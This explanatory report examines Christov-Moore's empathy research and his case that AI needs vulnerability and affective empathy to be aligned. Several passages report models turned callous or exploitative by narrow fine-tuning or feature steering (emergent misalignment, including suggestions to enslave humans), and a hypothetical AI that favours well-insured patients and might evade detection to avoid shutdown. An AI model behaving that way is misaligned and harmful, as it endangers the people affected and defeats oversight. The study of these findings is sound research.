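# Leonardo Christov-Moore's case for AI alignment through homeostasis and empathy

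## Who Christov-Moore is and what his studies of human empathy found

Leonardo Christov-Moore is a neuroscientist who studies empathy and has more recently written about artificial intelligence. He argues that an AI system will reliably avoid harming others only if it has a vulnerable self to maintain and registers harm to others as harm to itself. He thinks skill at reading people's feelings would not be enough, because a system can recognize that someone is suffering and have no reason to care.

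Christov-Moore did his doctoral and early postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with Marco Iacoboni, a psychiatrist known for research on imitation. He then moved to the Brain and Creativity Institute at the University of Southern California, where the neurologist Antonio Damasio is based. Damasio and Kingson Man have proposed machines that regulate their own internal state. Christov-Moore now works at the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. His argument about AI appeared in 2023. Its first premise, which goes back to his time at UCLA, is that people treat others well largely because their brains process other people's pain and emotion as if they were their own.

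Alignment means making an AI system pursue aims and respect limits that people would endorse. Cognitive empathy means working out what state another is in without sharing it, as a good interrogator does. In affective empathy, the other's state moves the observer, so that their distress counts as the observer's own. Christov-Moore holds that affective empathy rests on self-other resonance, the brain's tendency to process another's observed pain, emotion or movement much as it processes its own. People show this resonance when they wince at a needle going into someone else's hand.

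Homeostasis is how a body keeps its internal states, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range it needs to function. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Christov-Moore's proposals for machines draw on both ideas. His earlier experiments on people were about resonance and generosity.

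### The dictator game and the brain scans

Economists use the dictator game to measure giving that isn't strategic. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who can neither refuse the offer nor retaliate. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, but most people give some away.

Christov-Moore and Iacoboni (2016), in *Self-Other Resonance, Its Control and Prosocial Inclinations*, had 20 adults play 24 rounds each of a game. In each round, players had $10 to divide with a new recipient, shown on screen with a neutral face, a name, and a yearly income that was either low ($18,000 to $30,000) or high ($70,000 to $200,000). Half of the profiles represented real people in Los Angeles, and the researchers paid out the divisions from randomly drawn rounds. To minimize the influence of worries about reputation, players sat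 alone in a closed room, and a researcher they never met scored their answers under an ID number. Because of this privacy, the researchers could not scan players' brains during the game.

The scans came from two tasks that did not involve money. In one, participants watched videos of a human hand being pierced by a hypodermic needle, being touched by a cotton swab, or lying still. Nobody told them to empathise. In the other, they looked at photographs of angry, fearful, happy and sad faces or imitated the expressions. Christov-Moore and Iacoboni then looked for brain areas where activity during these tasks correlated with how much a person gave away in the game.

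Players gave $6.18 on average to low-income recipients and $2.63 to high-income ones. In the needle task, those who gave more had stronger responses in the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, and in the posterior insula, which is involved in experiencing pain. In the faces task, people who were generous to poor recipients had more activity in the left amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. In parts of the prefrontal cortex, which plans and restrains behaviour, stronger activity went with smaller gifts, and in the faces task it went specifically with smaller gifts to the rich. People also gave less if, while they copied faces, their amygdala became more closely coupled to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to regulate emotion. The same kind of analysis found nothing in the needle task.

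Christov-Moore and Iacoboni think that resonance raises the value a person sets on someone else's welfare, and that control from the prefrontal cortex lowers it to suit the context. Christov-Moore told UCLA's press office that the resonance areas seem to follow "a neural Golden Rule". The UCLA release, which Neuroscience News ran as *Are We Hard Wired for Altruism?*, also says that the third of participants with the strongest resonance (six or seven of 20 people) gave away about 75% of their money.

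Christov-Moore and Iacoboni concede that a hidden factor, such as how engaged a person was in the whole session, might produce both the brain responses and the gifts. They think this is unlikely, since extra attention would not explain why the control areas were less active in generous people. A harder problem is that they used the sign of a correlation as a guide to an area's role. They counted a patch of left motor cortex as a control area because activity there went with smaller gifts and because stimulating motor cortex can relieve some chronic pain. In a later study, Christov-Moore listed motor cortex among the resonance areas. The theory is easier to confirm than it should be because the same kind of tissue can be assigned to either group.

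### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

A correlation cannot show that prefrontal activity reduces giving. To test that directly, Christov-Moore, Sugiyama and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing generosity by disrupting prefrontal cortex*, disrupted the activity with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head induces small currents in the brain tissue below. They used 600 pulses in 40 seconds, a pattern that dampens activity in the target area for some time afterwards. Of 58 participants, 19 received it over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (towards the side of the head), 19 over the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (near the midline) and 20 over a control site. In the earlier experiment, activity at the prefrontal targets had correlated with giving less to the rich than to the poor. Five to seven minutes after the stimulation, everyone played the dictator game,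 again in private.

The logic is simple enough. If the prefrontal cortex restrains selfishness, disrupting it should make people give less. If it restrains generosity, they should give more. They gave more:

| Site of stimulation | People | Mean offer to low-income recipients | Mean offer to high-income recipients | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | $5.29 | $1.22 | $3.26 |
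| Dorsomedial | 19 | $6.88 | $1.98 | $4.43 |
| Dorsolateral | 19 | $5.85 | $3.00 | $4.43 |

Press accounts differ on the control site and on who got the extra money. The control site was the right MT/V5, a visual area that responds to motion. The UCLA release correctly described it as having to do with sight, but Victoria Sayo Turner, in Scientific American's *It Takes Effort to be Selfish*, placed it in "unrelated motor areas". Turner correctly reported that disrupting the dorsolateral area raised offers to high-income recipients, while disrupting the dorsomedial area raised offers to low-income ones. The release said, less precisely, that the dorsomedial group gave more "overall". Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the dorsolateral area applies context, such as the thought that a rich person does not need the money, while the dorsomedial area restrains generosity more steadily.

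The release also put the increase at 50%, a figure that Mindy Weisberger repeated in Live Science's *Your Giving Brain*. The means in the table give an increase of about 36% for each prefrontal group.

The overall difference between the three groups fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08), but the interaction between stimulation site and recipient's income was significant (p = 0.022). The two follow-up comparisons were also significant, but the team ran them as one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The dorsolateral result (p = 0.003) is strong either way, while the dorsomedial one (p = 0.036) would miss the threshold on an ordinary two-tailed test.

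The experiment is causal evidence that disrupting the two prefrontal areas changes how much people give. Christov-Moore said in the release that the disruption seems to "free your ability to feel for others". The idea that it changes giving by releasing resonance remains an interpretation, because nobody measured what participants felt, or how strongly they resonated with anyone, after the stimulation. Their scores on an empathy questionnaire did not predict their offers either.

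### Refusing to harm, and the brain at rest

Giving away a few dollars is quite different from declining to hurt people, which matters most for AI. Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017) studied something closer to that in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*. They scanned 19 people watching the needle videos, and at least a month later gave them ten moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version, a harmful act prevents something worse. For example, smothering a crying baby keeps soldiers from finding and killing a group of townspeople. In the other version, the same act achieves little. In the baby dilemma, the soldiers would only force the townspeople into hard labour.

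Two versions are necessary because a person might refuse to do harm either because of its outcome or because they reject harm whatever the outcome. Using both versions, the researchers can score these two tendencies separately. R1 is the share of cases in which a person rejects harm that does not lead to a better outcome, and R2 is the share in which they reject harm that does. The tendency to go by outcomes is U = R1 − R2, and the tendency to refuse harm whatever the outcome is D = R2 / (1 − U). Someone who rejects 90% of the harms that don't lead to a better outcome and 50% of those that do has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

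Stronger activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus during the needle videos predicted a higher D, and no brain response predicted U. This area is involved in performing and understanding movement. The emotional areas that usually respond to another's pain also responded, but their activity did not predict refusal to harm. Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni infer that people who refuse to harm are partly drawing on a bodily simulation of what the harm would be like, an idea that matters for Christov-Moore's later emphasis on giving machines a body. They add that 19 people may have been too few to detect a role for the emotional areas, and that they never asked participants what they felt. The mean they report for U is −0.41, which by the formula would mean that people accepted pointless harm more readily than harm that saved lives, but an error in sign or coding seems more likely. In UCLA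 Health's *Mirror neuron activity predicts people's decision-making in moral dilemmas, UCLA study finds*, Iacoboni said the work confirmed a causal role for concern about others' pain, although the published results are correlations.

In a fourth study, *Predicting Empathy From Resting State Brain Connectivity* (2020), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues scanned 58 people for six minutes with no task, while they looked at a cross and let their minds wander. The team chose 34 resonance areas and 22 control areas in advance and measured how closely activity in each pair fluctuated together. They then trained a statistical model on most of the participants to predict the others' questionnaire scores for empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in distress. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.22 for the resonance and control areas combined, and at 0.37 for the network that handles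 touch and movement. Randomly chosen areas did not predict the scores. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people, and the method cannot show whether stronger or weaker coupling between areas goes with more concern.

All of these studies used small samples. With 20 people, two unrelated measurements will correlate at 0.44 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Christov-Moore and his co-authors corrected for the thousands of locations compared in a brain scan, but correlations that survive such a search tend to be larger than the true ones. The studies may also share participants. The resting-scan and stimulation groups each have 30 women and 28 men, with the same age range, and the dilemma group is one person smaller than the first scanner group. If each pair is largely the same people, the four studies tested about 80 individuals,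 not 155.

### Does control hold generosity back?

Christov-Moore infers from the stimulation study that people's first impulse is to share, and that control restrains it. Other laboratories have tested the idea, with mixed results.

The closest test is a Moscow study by Zinchenko, Savelo and Klucharev (2021), *Role of the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations*. They set their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then applied the same kind of stimulation to 46 people, half over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and half over the visual control site. Everyone played the dictator game and a generosity game, in which the player's own share is fixed at six units and the player chooses only how much the other person gets. If prefrontal control restrains a general impulse to benefit others, disrupting it should raise giving in both games. If it restrains selfishness,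 disrupting it should lower giving in the dictator game and leave it unchanged in the generosity game.

Neither prediction was fully confirmed. In the dictator game, people gave about 8% more after prefrontal stimulation than after control stimulation (4.99 units against 4.63). In the generosity game there was no reliable difference (7.31 against 7.55). Zinchenko and colleagues call this partial support for the view that control restrains generosity. The dictator game result is a second finding in the same direction, from a different country and without faces or incomes on the screen. The effect is small, though, and its very low p-value (below 0.0001) comes from a test that treats some 6,000 decisions per group as independent when only 23 people made them. The printed coordinates put the stimulation about two centimetres from the original spot, but they are the original three numbers in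 a different order, possibly by mistake.

A defender of Christov-Moore can answer that when giving costs people nothing, they aren't tempted to keep the money, so control has no role. That is fair, but it narrows the claim to how people settle a conflict between their own gain and someone else's. It also leaves room for a more mundane explanation, that the stimulation may make people care a little less about their own money and no more about anyone else. That would also raise giving in the dictator game without changing behavior in the generosity game.

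Older evidence points the other way. In 2006 researchers in Zurich disrupted the right prefrontal cortex of men playing the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Biello reported in *Brain Zaps for Generosity* that almost 45% of these men accepted the most unfair offers, against about 9% of men who had no stimulation. The usual reading is that the men lost the self-control to turn down money on principle. Christov-Moore replies that accepting a bad offer also leaves the other player better off, so it might be an act of generosity. That is possible, but because accepting pays both players, the choice could reflect either greed or kindness. The dictator game suits this question better, though the order of play seems to matter there too. Zinchenko and colleagues cite one experiment in which disrupting the same region made people less fair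 when they played the dictator game straight after the ultimatum game.

Speer and Boksem (2019), in *Decoding fairness motivations from multivariate brain activity patterns*, could tell generous players from selfish ones by their patterns of brain activity during the choice itself. They concluded that encouraging generosity would take more cognitive control as well as more empathy, which also makes the role of control less clear. Control may serve whatever goal a person has at the time, and in a private game with a well-off stranger, that goal may often be to keep the money.

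The evidence for the other half of the theory, that affective empathy drives giving, is more mixed than the UCLA studies suggest. In *Do Empathic Individuals Behave More Prosocially?*, Schaefer, Kühnel and colleagues (2021) scanned 41 people as they played 60 rounds of a dictator game, and could analyse 38 of them. Each round offered two ways of dividing €15, one slightly better for the player and one slightly better for an unknown recipient. People who scored higher on empathic concern chose the generous option less often (r = −0.40), whereas the UCLA scanner study had found a modest positive link between empathic concern and gifts to the poor.

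I would not put much weight on the negative sign. Schaefer and colleagues found no link between empathy and the amount of money given, and the correlation over the first three rounds was weak and not significant.

Studies often fail to find the expected positive link between empathy and giving. Schaefer and colleagues list one experiment that induced empathy in players and saw no change in giving, another that found no effect of individual differences in empathy, and a third that did find a positive link, in a single-round game with a social framing.

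Their explanation is that the recipient was nobody in particular, and empathy needs someone to feel for. Concern does tend to predict helping in studies where participants watch a person in pain and can help. Schaefer and colleagues also cite work by Gallo and others showing that the somatosensory cortex plays a causal part in such help, the kind of evidence the UCLA stimulation study lacked. The 2026 review *How helping others helps us* similarly concludes that the engagement of the brain systems involved varies with motive, context and task, and that these systems do not correspond neatly to empathic concern. Resonance probably does move people to help a victim they can see. The evidence that it governs what they do for a stranger on a screen is much weaker, and neither finding is enough to support the claim that generosity is the human default.

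### From people to machines

Even read favourably, these experiments cannot show that vulnerability is necessary for care, which is the part of Christov-Moore's argument that bears most on AI. They compare people who resonate more with people who resonate less, but every participant had a body that feels pain. None of the experiments compared people with beings that have nothing to lose.

An AI system also lacks a human's first impulses. When stimulation reduces activity in a person's prefrontal cortex, the impulses that emerge were shaped by evolution and upbringing. An AI system's behavior without restraints would depend on its training instead, and might not be generous at all.

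People also resonate more with members of their own group and with those they trust, so a machine that copied human resonance faithfully would copy this favouritism too. Control is useful too. After dorsolateral disruption, participants gave the extra money mainly to recipients with high incomes, who needed it least. Christov-Moore said that these participants had temporarily lost the ability to let social judgments affect their behaviour, an ability that an engineer would presumably want to keep.

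Christov-Moore's 2023 paper bases its argument about machines on a different comparison, with people who understand others' feelings but are not moved by them. The human data give reason for caution here too. Schaefer and colleagues note that people with very little empathy, such as psychopaths, tend towards antisocial behaviour, but they also cite a meta-analysis by Vachon and others that found only a weak relation between empathy and aggression.

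## The 2023 argument that AI without feeling resembles a sociopath

In July 2023, Christov-Moore applied his argument to machines in *Preventing antisocial robots*, a paper in *Science Robotics*. His nine co-authors included Iacoboni, Damasio, Man and Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at the Brain and Creativity Institute. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) object that work on artificial empathy has taught machines to recognize feelings or act them out, but has left out affect. They argue that a machine with only those skills will tend to behave like a sociopath.

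Their argument has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems find solutions that nobody foresaw, some of them irreversibly harmful, and no list of rules can cover them all.
2. A system that reads others' feelings without sharing them has no reason to spare them.
3. Only a system with a vulnerable self, which events can damage, can share feelings.
4. A system that registers harm to others as harm to itself will avoid causing it.

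Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that engineers should make AI systems vulnerable and give them affective as well as cognitive empathy. In their abstract, they call such AI "necessary" to prevent sociopathic robots, which is a much stronger claim than calling it helpful.

This report takes two parts of the argument from interviews in Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, which the University of Southern California (USC) published in January 2026. Kaplan explained why rules can't cover every situation, and Damasio gave the plainest version of the fourth premise, that an empathic AI has to make its decisions "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Damasio is describing how the AI should decide, and his "as if" leaves open whether it is conscious. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano calls for consciousness itself in "Without Consciousness,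 AIs Will Be Sociopaths", an article that AE Studio, a technology company, lists beside the 2023 paper.

Other researchers had already proposed that a robot can treat people ethically only if it can empathize with them. *Artificial consciousness* recounts that one of them, Asada, simulated a nervous system for pain in a robot, along with a mirror system that let it share the pain of others.

### How the machine would learn

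Christov-Moore and his co-authors propose to train such a system in stages. The agent first learns to keep itself intact in an environment that can damage it. It then learns to predict the other agents around it and is penalized for its errors. In the final stage, it maps their states onto its own, so that it registers damage to them as damage to itself. It also weighs several viewpoints in a single decision.

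A warehouse robot trained this way would first learn to avoid falling crates and flat batteries. It would then learn that a tired co-worker moves unpredictably, because wrong guesses about where the co-worker will step end in collisions. After the last stage, the robot would treat a plan that saves ten minutes but risks dropping a crate on the co-worker as if the crate might fall on the robot itself.

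The order makes sense because an agent with no condition of its own would have nothing to map another's condition onto. But at the end of the second stage, the agent protects itself, reads others well and shares none of their feelings. This agent fits the paper's definition of a sociopath and has more at stake than a chatbot does, so much depends on the final stage working. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) later tried a simple version of that stage with simulated agents.

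### Harms that nobody foresaw

Kaplan told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things its makers did not anticipate will also be able to do unanticipated harm. Crable's example is a program for scheduling surgery that starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more. Threatening the system with shutdown might only encourage it to avoid detection. Someone might also have to reach a large robot or a self-driving car to switch it off, and might not get there in time.

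Few people who build such systems would disagree. In an older Scientific American article, the makers of one robot conceded that programming the right behaviour for every situation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, so they gave it a general ethical principle for choosing its actions. The failure of rule lists is a reason to want something that carries over to new cases, but shared feeling is only one candidate.

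AI companies mostly rely on training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. In constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticizes and ranks answers by written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ones. Both methods train the model rather than give it rules to look up, and developers hope it will extend what it has learned to situations nobody wrote down. Christov-Moore hopes empathy will do the same, but he wants the system's preferences to come from its stake in its own condition, whereas developers build them from judgements about its answers.

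What a model learns this way can lead to harmful behavior in unrelated situations. In work first posted in February 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model by training it a little further on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. But when the researchers asked for its opinion on AI and humans, or for things to do when bored, its suggestions included enslaving humans, taking expired medication and killing one's husband. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student whom Kaplan advises at USC, told Crable that a few wrong answers to trivia questions can have the same effect. One model that had been told Paris was the capital of Germany went on to make racist remarks and talk about killing humans.

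These results strongly support the premise about unforeseen harm. They offer less support for the comparison with sociopaths, because a cold agent pursuing a goal gains nothing by telling a bored stranger to take expired medicine. The model seems instead to have adopted the role of a villain, learned from human writing. Consistent with this, Wang and others found that narrow fine-tuning can activate internal features that correspond to a "bad persona", according to *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

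An empathic machine could be just as fragile. Dieter Vanderelst and a colleague programmed one small humanoid robot to help another, which stood in for a person. The colleague explained in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that a very simple change to the helper's logic made it competitive or aggressive. A robot that treats a person's distress as bad for itself has a similar weakness, because reversing one sign in its calculation would make it seek out that distress.

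### Understanding without sharing

The second premise draws on a common picture of the sociopath as someone who understands other people's feelings but is unmoved by them. Lulla and colleagues tested a similar idea in 318 adults recruited online. They measured the "Dark Triad", three antisocial traits that often occur together: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). In an empathy questionnaire, participants answered separate questions about reading others' emotions, feeling concern for them, and taking pleasure in their pain. They also played games of risk and deception and judged moral dilemmas.

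The researchers then used a statistical method that discards weak predictors to see which measures went with each trait. For psychopathy, in the 277 people with complete data, the method kept only low concern for others, pleasure in others' pain, sex and age, and discarded skill at reading emotions. The four remaining measures together accounted for about 54% of the differences in people's psychopathy scores. This fits Christov-Moore's argument as far as it goes, since people who scored high on psychopathy had less fellow feeling but were no worse than others at reading emotions.

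There are limits to how far it goes. The volunteers were ordinary adults, few of whom would meet a clinical standard for psychopathy, and they rated their own skill at reading emotions. People high in narcissism gave themselves better ratings, which may only show that they think well of themselves. (The statistical model for narcissism also predicted worse than guessing the average for everyone.)

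Pleasure in others' pain carried more than twice the weight of low concern in predicting psychopathy. A machine that feels nothing cannot enjoy anyone's suffering, so on this evidence it lacks the feature most closely tied to psychopathy in humans. Lulla and colleagues treat that pleasure as the central link between the three dark traits, but concern ranks higher in their own network analysis of traits and empathy (1.21 against 1.00). That result better supports Christov-Moore's argument.

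A human sociopath also wants things, such as money, status or revenge. Some people would like a robot that understands feelings precisely because it would have no feelings or wants of its own. In the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven responses (8.3%) expressed this view, and one participant compared such a robot to "an advanced personal assistant".

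Christov-Moore can answer that a machine doesn't need malice or greed to be dangerous. Manipulating people may help it achieve whatever goal its developers give it, and it will manipulate them better if it can predict when they are most vulnerable. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that the ability to read feelings does not restrain an agent. To conclude that such an agent has no reason to spare anyone, Christov-Moore would also have to show that neither its goals nor its training can give it one.

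### Fine-tuning for dark traits

Lulla's experiments on language models bear directly on whether training can do that. Her team fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in eight ways each, producing 56 altered models. Each training example paired a statement from a personality questionnaire with the most extreme answer. A Machiavellian model, for instance, learned from 36 statements to agree strongly that it is wise to flatter important people. "Light" versions learned the opposite answers.

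The dark models then scored higher on a Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no statements with the training set. The Machiavellian versions scored almost the same as the unaltered models on self-rated skill at reading emotions (3.63 out of 5, against 3.62), but their score for *not* enjoying others' suffering fell from 4.64 to 2.39.

The team also gave the models paired dilemmas like those in Christov-Moore's 2017 study with Conway and Iacoboni, so the formula from that study can be applied to the published averages. The formula calculates U, the tendency to choose based on outcomes, and D, the tendency to refuse harm whatever the outcome.

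| Models | Accepted harm without a better outcome | Accepted harm with a better outcome | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Dark | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Fine-tuning reduced D by a third to a half in every dark version, and changed U much less. In the 2017 study, brain responses to seeing a needle go into someone's hand likewise predicted D but not U. However, these models have no bodily response to lose. They have probably learned from human writing that callous people are more willing to do harm.

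The training data used by Lulla and colleagues was closer to their tests than their description suggests. They say the data contained no explicit instructions to deceive or to reject empathy, and that the models generalized to areas in which they had no training. But the psychopathy set trained models to disagree that they usually feel guilty when they hurt others, and the Machiavellian set trained them to disagree that there is no excuse for lying. The models also had a standing instruction to simulate personality profiles for research.

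The results both support and challenge Christov-Moore's case. If 36 statements can turn a well-behaved model callous, its good behaviour was shallow, as he would expect of a system that only performs concern. But the light models averaged 1.89 on the Dark Triad questionnaire, against 2.73 for unaltered models, even though they had no more of a body or a self to protect than the dark ones. Training alone moved the scores in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that vulnerability is necessary, at least if questionnaire answers are a fair guide to conduct.

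### Callousness inside a model

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to go with a recognizable theme. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and looked for the features that differed most between the two. They strengthened three of these, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", while the model answered questions.

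On a five-point scale, the model's scores rose from 1.77 to 3.73 for callousness and from 1.25 to 2.33 for enjoyment of others' suffering, while its score for caring fell from 5.00 to 4.00. Its score for reading emotions fell less, from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla describe that ability as intact and compare the result with the pattern in people high in dark traits. The result suggests that a model can lose much of its expressed concern and keep most of its expressed understanding, which is consistent with the second premise.

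"Intact" is generous, though, because the model also got worse at reading emotions. The paper's main result is a shift of 0.77 on a five-point scale toward darker choices in everyday scenarios. Dividing that shift by the tiny variation between five repeated runs of one model gives an effect size of 10.62, which is enormous by the standards of psychology. The same calculation gives an effect size of about 10 for the drop in reading emotions.

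Before any intervention, this model's self-ratings were the reverse of a sociopath's profile, with the top mark for caring and a lower one for reading emotions. This is the most awkward result for Christov-Moore. Lulla's seven unaltered models had the same profile, scoring 4.53 for concern and 3.62 for reading emotions.

He would say that a model trained to please people will naturally describe itself as caring. Berg and Lulla have evidence that such descriptions can mislead. When they strengthened three other features, chosen by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", the model described itself in darker terms but made the same choices in the scenarios. Those choices were themselves only numbers on a questionnaire, with nobody at risk. Such features affect what a model writes, much as an emotion might affect a person, but they aren't evidence that the model feels anything.

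Weakening the original three features didn't make the model reliably kinder either. It accepted pointless harm in 40% of dilemmas, up from 20%. Lulla had told Crable that strongly prosocial prompts left models "just kind of neutral". Perhaps a model that already gives itself the maximum rating for caring has little room to score higher.

### What ordinary training achieves

Steering made the model more exploitative but no more willing to lie. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training, which has concentrated on honesty, may have prevented an increase in lying. If so, ordinary training works on the behaviors developers target but leaves gaps elsewhere. The evidence for this is weak. In the main test of lying, the model gave the same answer even when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the test may not have measured deception at all. Steering also didn't change the model's answers to two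 questions about everyday dishonesty, but in Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuning study, dark models told an average of 1.44 lies in three trials, compared with 1.03 for unaltered models.

Other evidence is more favourable to ordinary training. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models messages from users who expressed dark traits to varying degrees. All the models mostly pushed back, although some also gave encouraging or ambivalent replies.

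Chatbots may also be easier to align than robots, which the 2023 paper covers too. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today that alignment research has made substantial progress with chatbots but not with robots. The worry about irreversible harm is stronger for robots because they can injure someone before anyone has checked their output, but that doesn't mean the remedy must be feeling.

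### Bloom's objection

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in his 2016 book *Against Empathy* that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to treating them well. He compares empathy to a spotlight that falls on one person at a time. He thinks it also favours people who are close or similar to us and is insensitive to numbers, so one suffering child can move us more than a thousand we never see. He recommends careful reasoning about how to help, along with compassion, which means wanting others to do well without feeling what they feel.

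Engineers might be able to correct empathy's bias. In the last stage of the proposed training, the agent weighs several viewpoints at once, and a machine need not share the human preference for its own group. But someone has to decide how much each viewpoint counts, and empathy cannot settle that because the weights are meant to correct empathy. The developers would need a standard of fairness, which they would have to write down or train in, as they do now.

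If Bloom is right about compassion, the second premise is also in doubt, because an agent could have a reason to spare people without sharing their feelings. Christov-Moore can reply that human compassion may grow out of shared feeling, and that nobody has met a compassionate person who has never suffered. Even if that is true of people, a machine might come to value others' welfare in another way.

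Bloom later co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), which reports tests of ChatGPT with prompts based on classic empathy experiments. Unlike people, ChatGPT did not avoid expressing empathy for strangers or tire of doing so. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft is warier of performed emotion. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026), he calls for design norms and laws to stop people from mistaking AI systems for sentient beings, whereas Christov-Moore wants the emotion that AI expresses to have something real behind it. ChatGPT's even-handed sympathy would prove little to him, because the system gives up nothing when it writes a kind sentence to a stranger.

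## Whether a machine with something to lose will help others

Four years before the *Science Robotics* paper, two of its co-authors proposed giving a machine a stake in its own condition. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that the usual definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, does not specify whose goals. A living thing has the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it, and they want machines to have a similar goal.

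Christov-Moore and his colleagues base their argument on the theory that, in creatures with minds, feelings express the state of life in the body. Hunger, for example, expresses a shortage of energy and pushes the animal to eat. A machine that kept its own internal states within a workable range might acquire an equivalent, a signal that reflects its condition and prompts it to act. This signal could function as a feeling whether or not the machine experienced anything.

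Man and Damasio look to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. These materials can stretch, tear and recover by degrees, whereas a steel arm mostly either works or doesn't. The work they cite includes an electronic skin that detects where it is damaged and soft circuits that heal themselves. The condition of a robot made this way could improve or worsen, and its sensors could track the change.

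Crable reported that Damasio has since received a US patent for the idea. As Crable describes it, programmers would have an AI treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. But favouring well-insured patients does not harm a computer the way a fall harms an animal's body, so someone would have to decide which actions are undesired and connect them to the health variables. The result would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary reward.

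### A network that regulates its own learning

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man and Damasio worked with Hartmut Neven of Google to try out a simple form of vulnerability in software. They trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how far the network adjusts itself after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it.

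At regular intervals, such as every 100 examples, the network could accept or reject a digit's effect. It classified the digit, then tested two simulated copies of itself on recent examples, one with its current learning rate and one with the rate the digit would produce. If the second copy was more accurate, the network adopted the new rate.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every image of a zero might suddenly count as a nine. When the labels didn't change, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, or one for every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. It had raised its learning rate to suit the pace of change, though it was slow to lower the rate when the labels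 changed less often.

This is evidence of adaptability but not of kindness, since the network had no one else to help. Even the benefit of vulnerability is uncertain, because the ordinary network's learning rate stayed at the low value where both networks had started. A network fixed at a higher rate would have been a fairer comparison. Man and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare their network with ADAM, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically.

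Man and colleagues explain that a network that misreads a digit can mispredict what the digit will do to it, which makes mistakes dangerous. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the network's guess, not the true digit. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 is offered the increase that goes with an 8, as it expected. Unless the full program works differently, misreading a digit cannot harm the network in the way they describe, and much of the intended vulnerability is missing.

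Man and colleagues recognize that a machine built to preserve itself could cause trouble. They suggest giving it more feeling, so that it can also understand the self-interest of others.

### Food sharing between simulated agents

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents that look after themselves would also look after each other. They used homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns reward by bringing its internal state closer to a preferred state. The distance from that state is the agent's drive, D, and the reward for each step is the fall in drive, multiplied by a constant:

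reward = β × (D before − D after)

A hungry agent that eats earns a reward, and one that goes hungry loses the same amount.

The simplest of their three environments copies an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy High. An agent that is High and gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it is fed. The run ends if either agent is Low for ten steps in a row.

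Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, running each 20 times:

- One with no empathy responded only to its own energy.
- One with cognitive empathy could also observe the Partner's energy.
- One with affective empathy could not observe the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's drive.
- One with full empathy had both.

For the last two, the formula for drive was D = D_self + w × D_partner, with the weight w set at 0.5. This homeostatic coupling makes the Partner's hunger count half as much as the Possessor's own.

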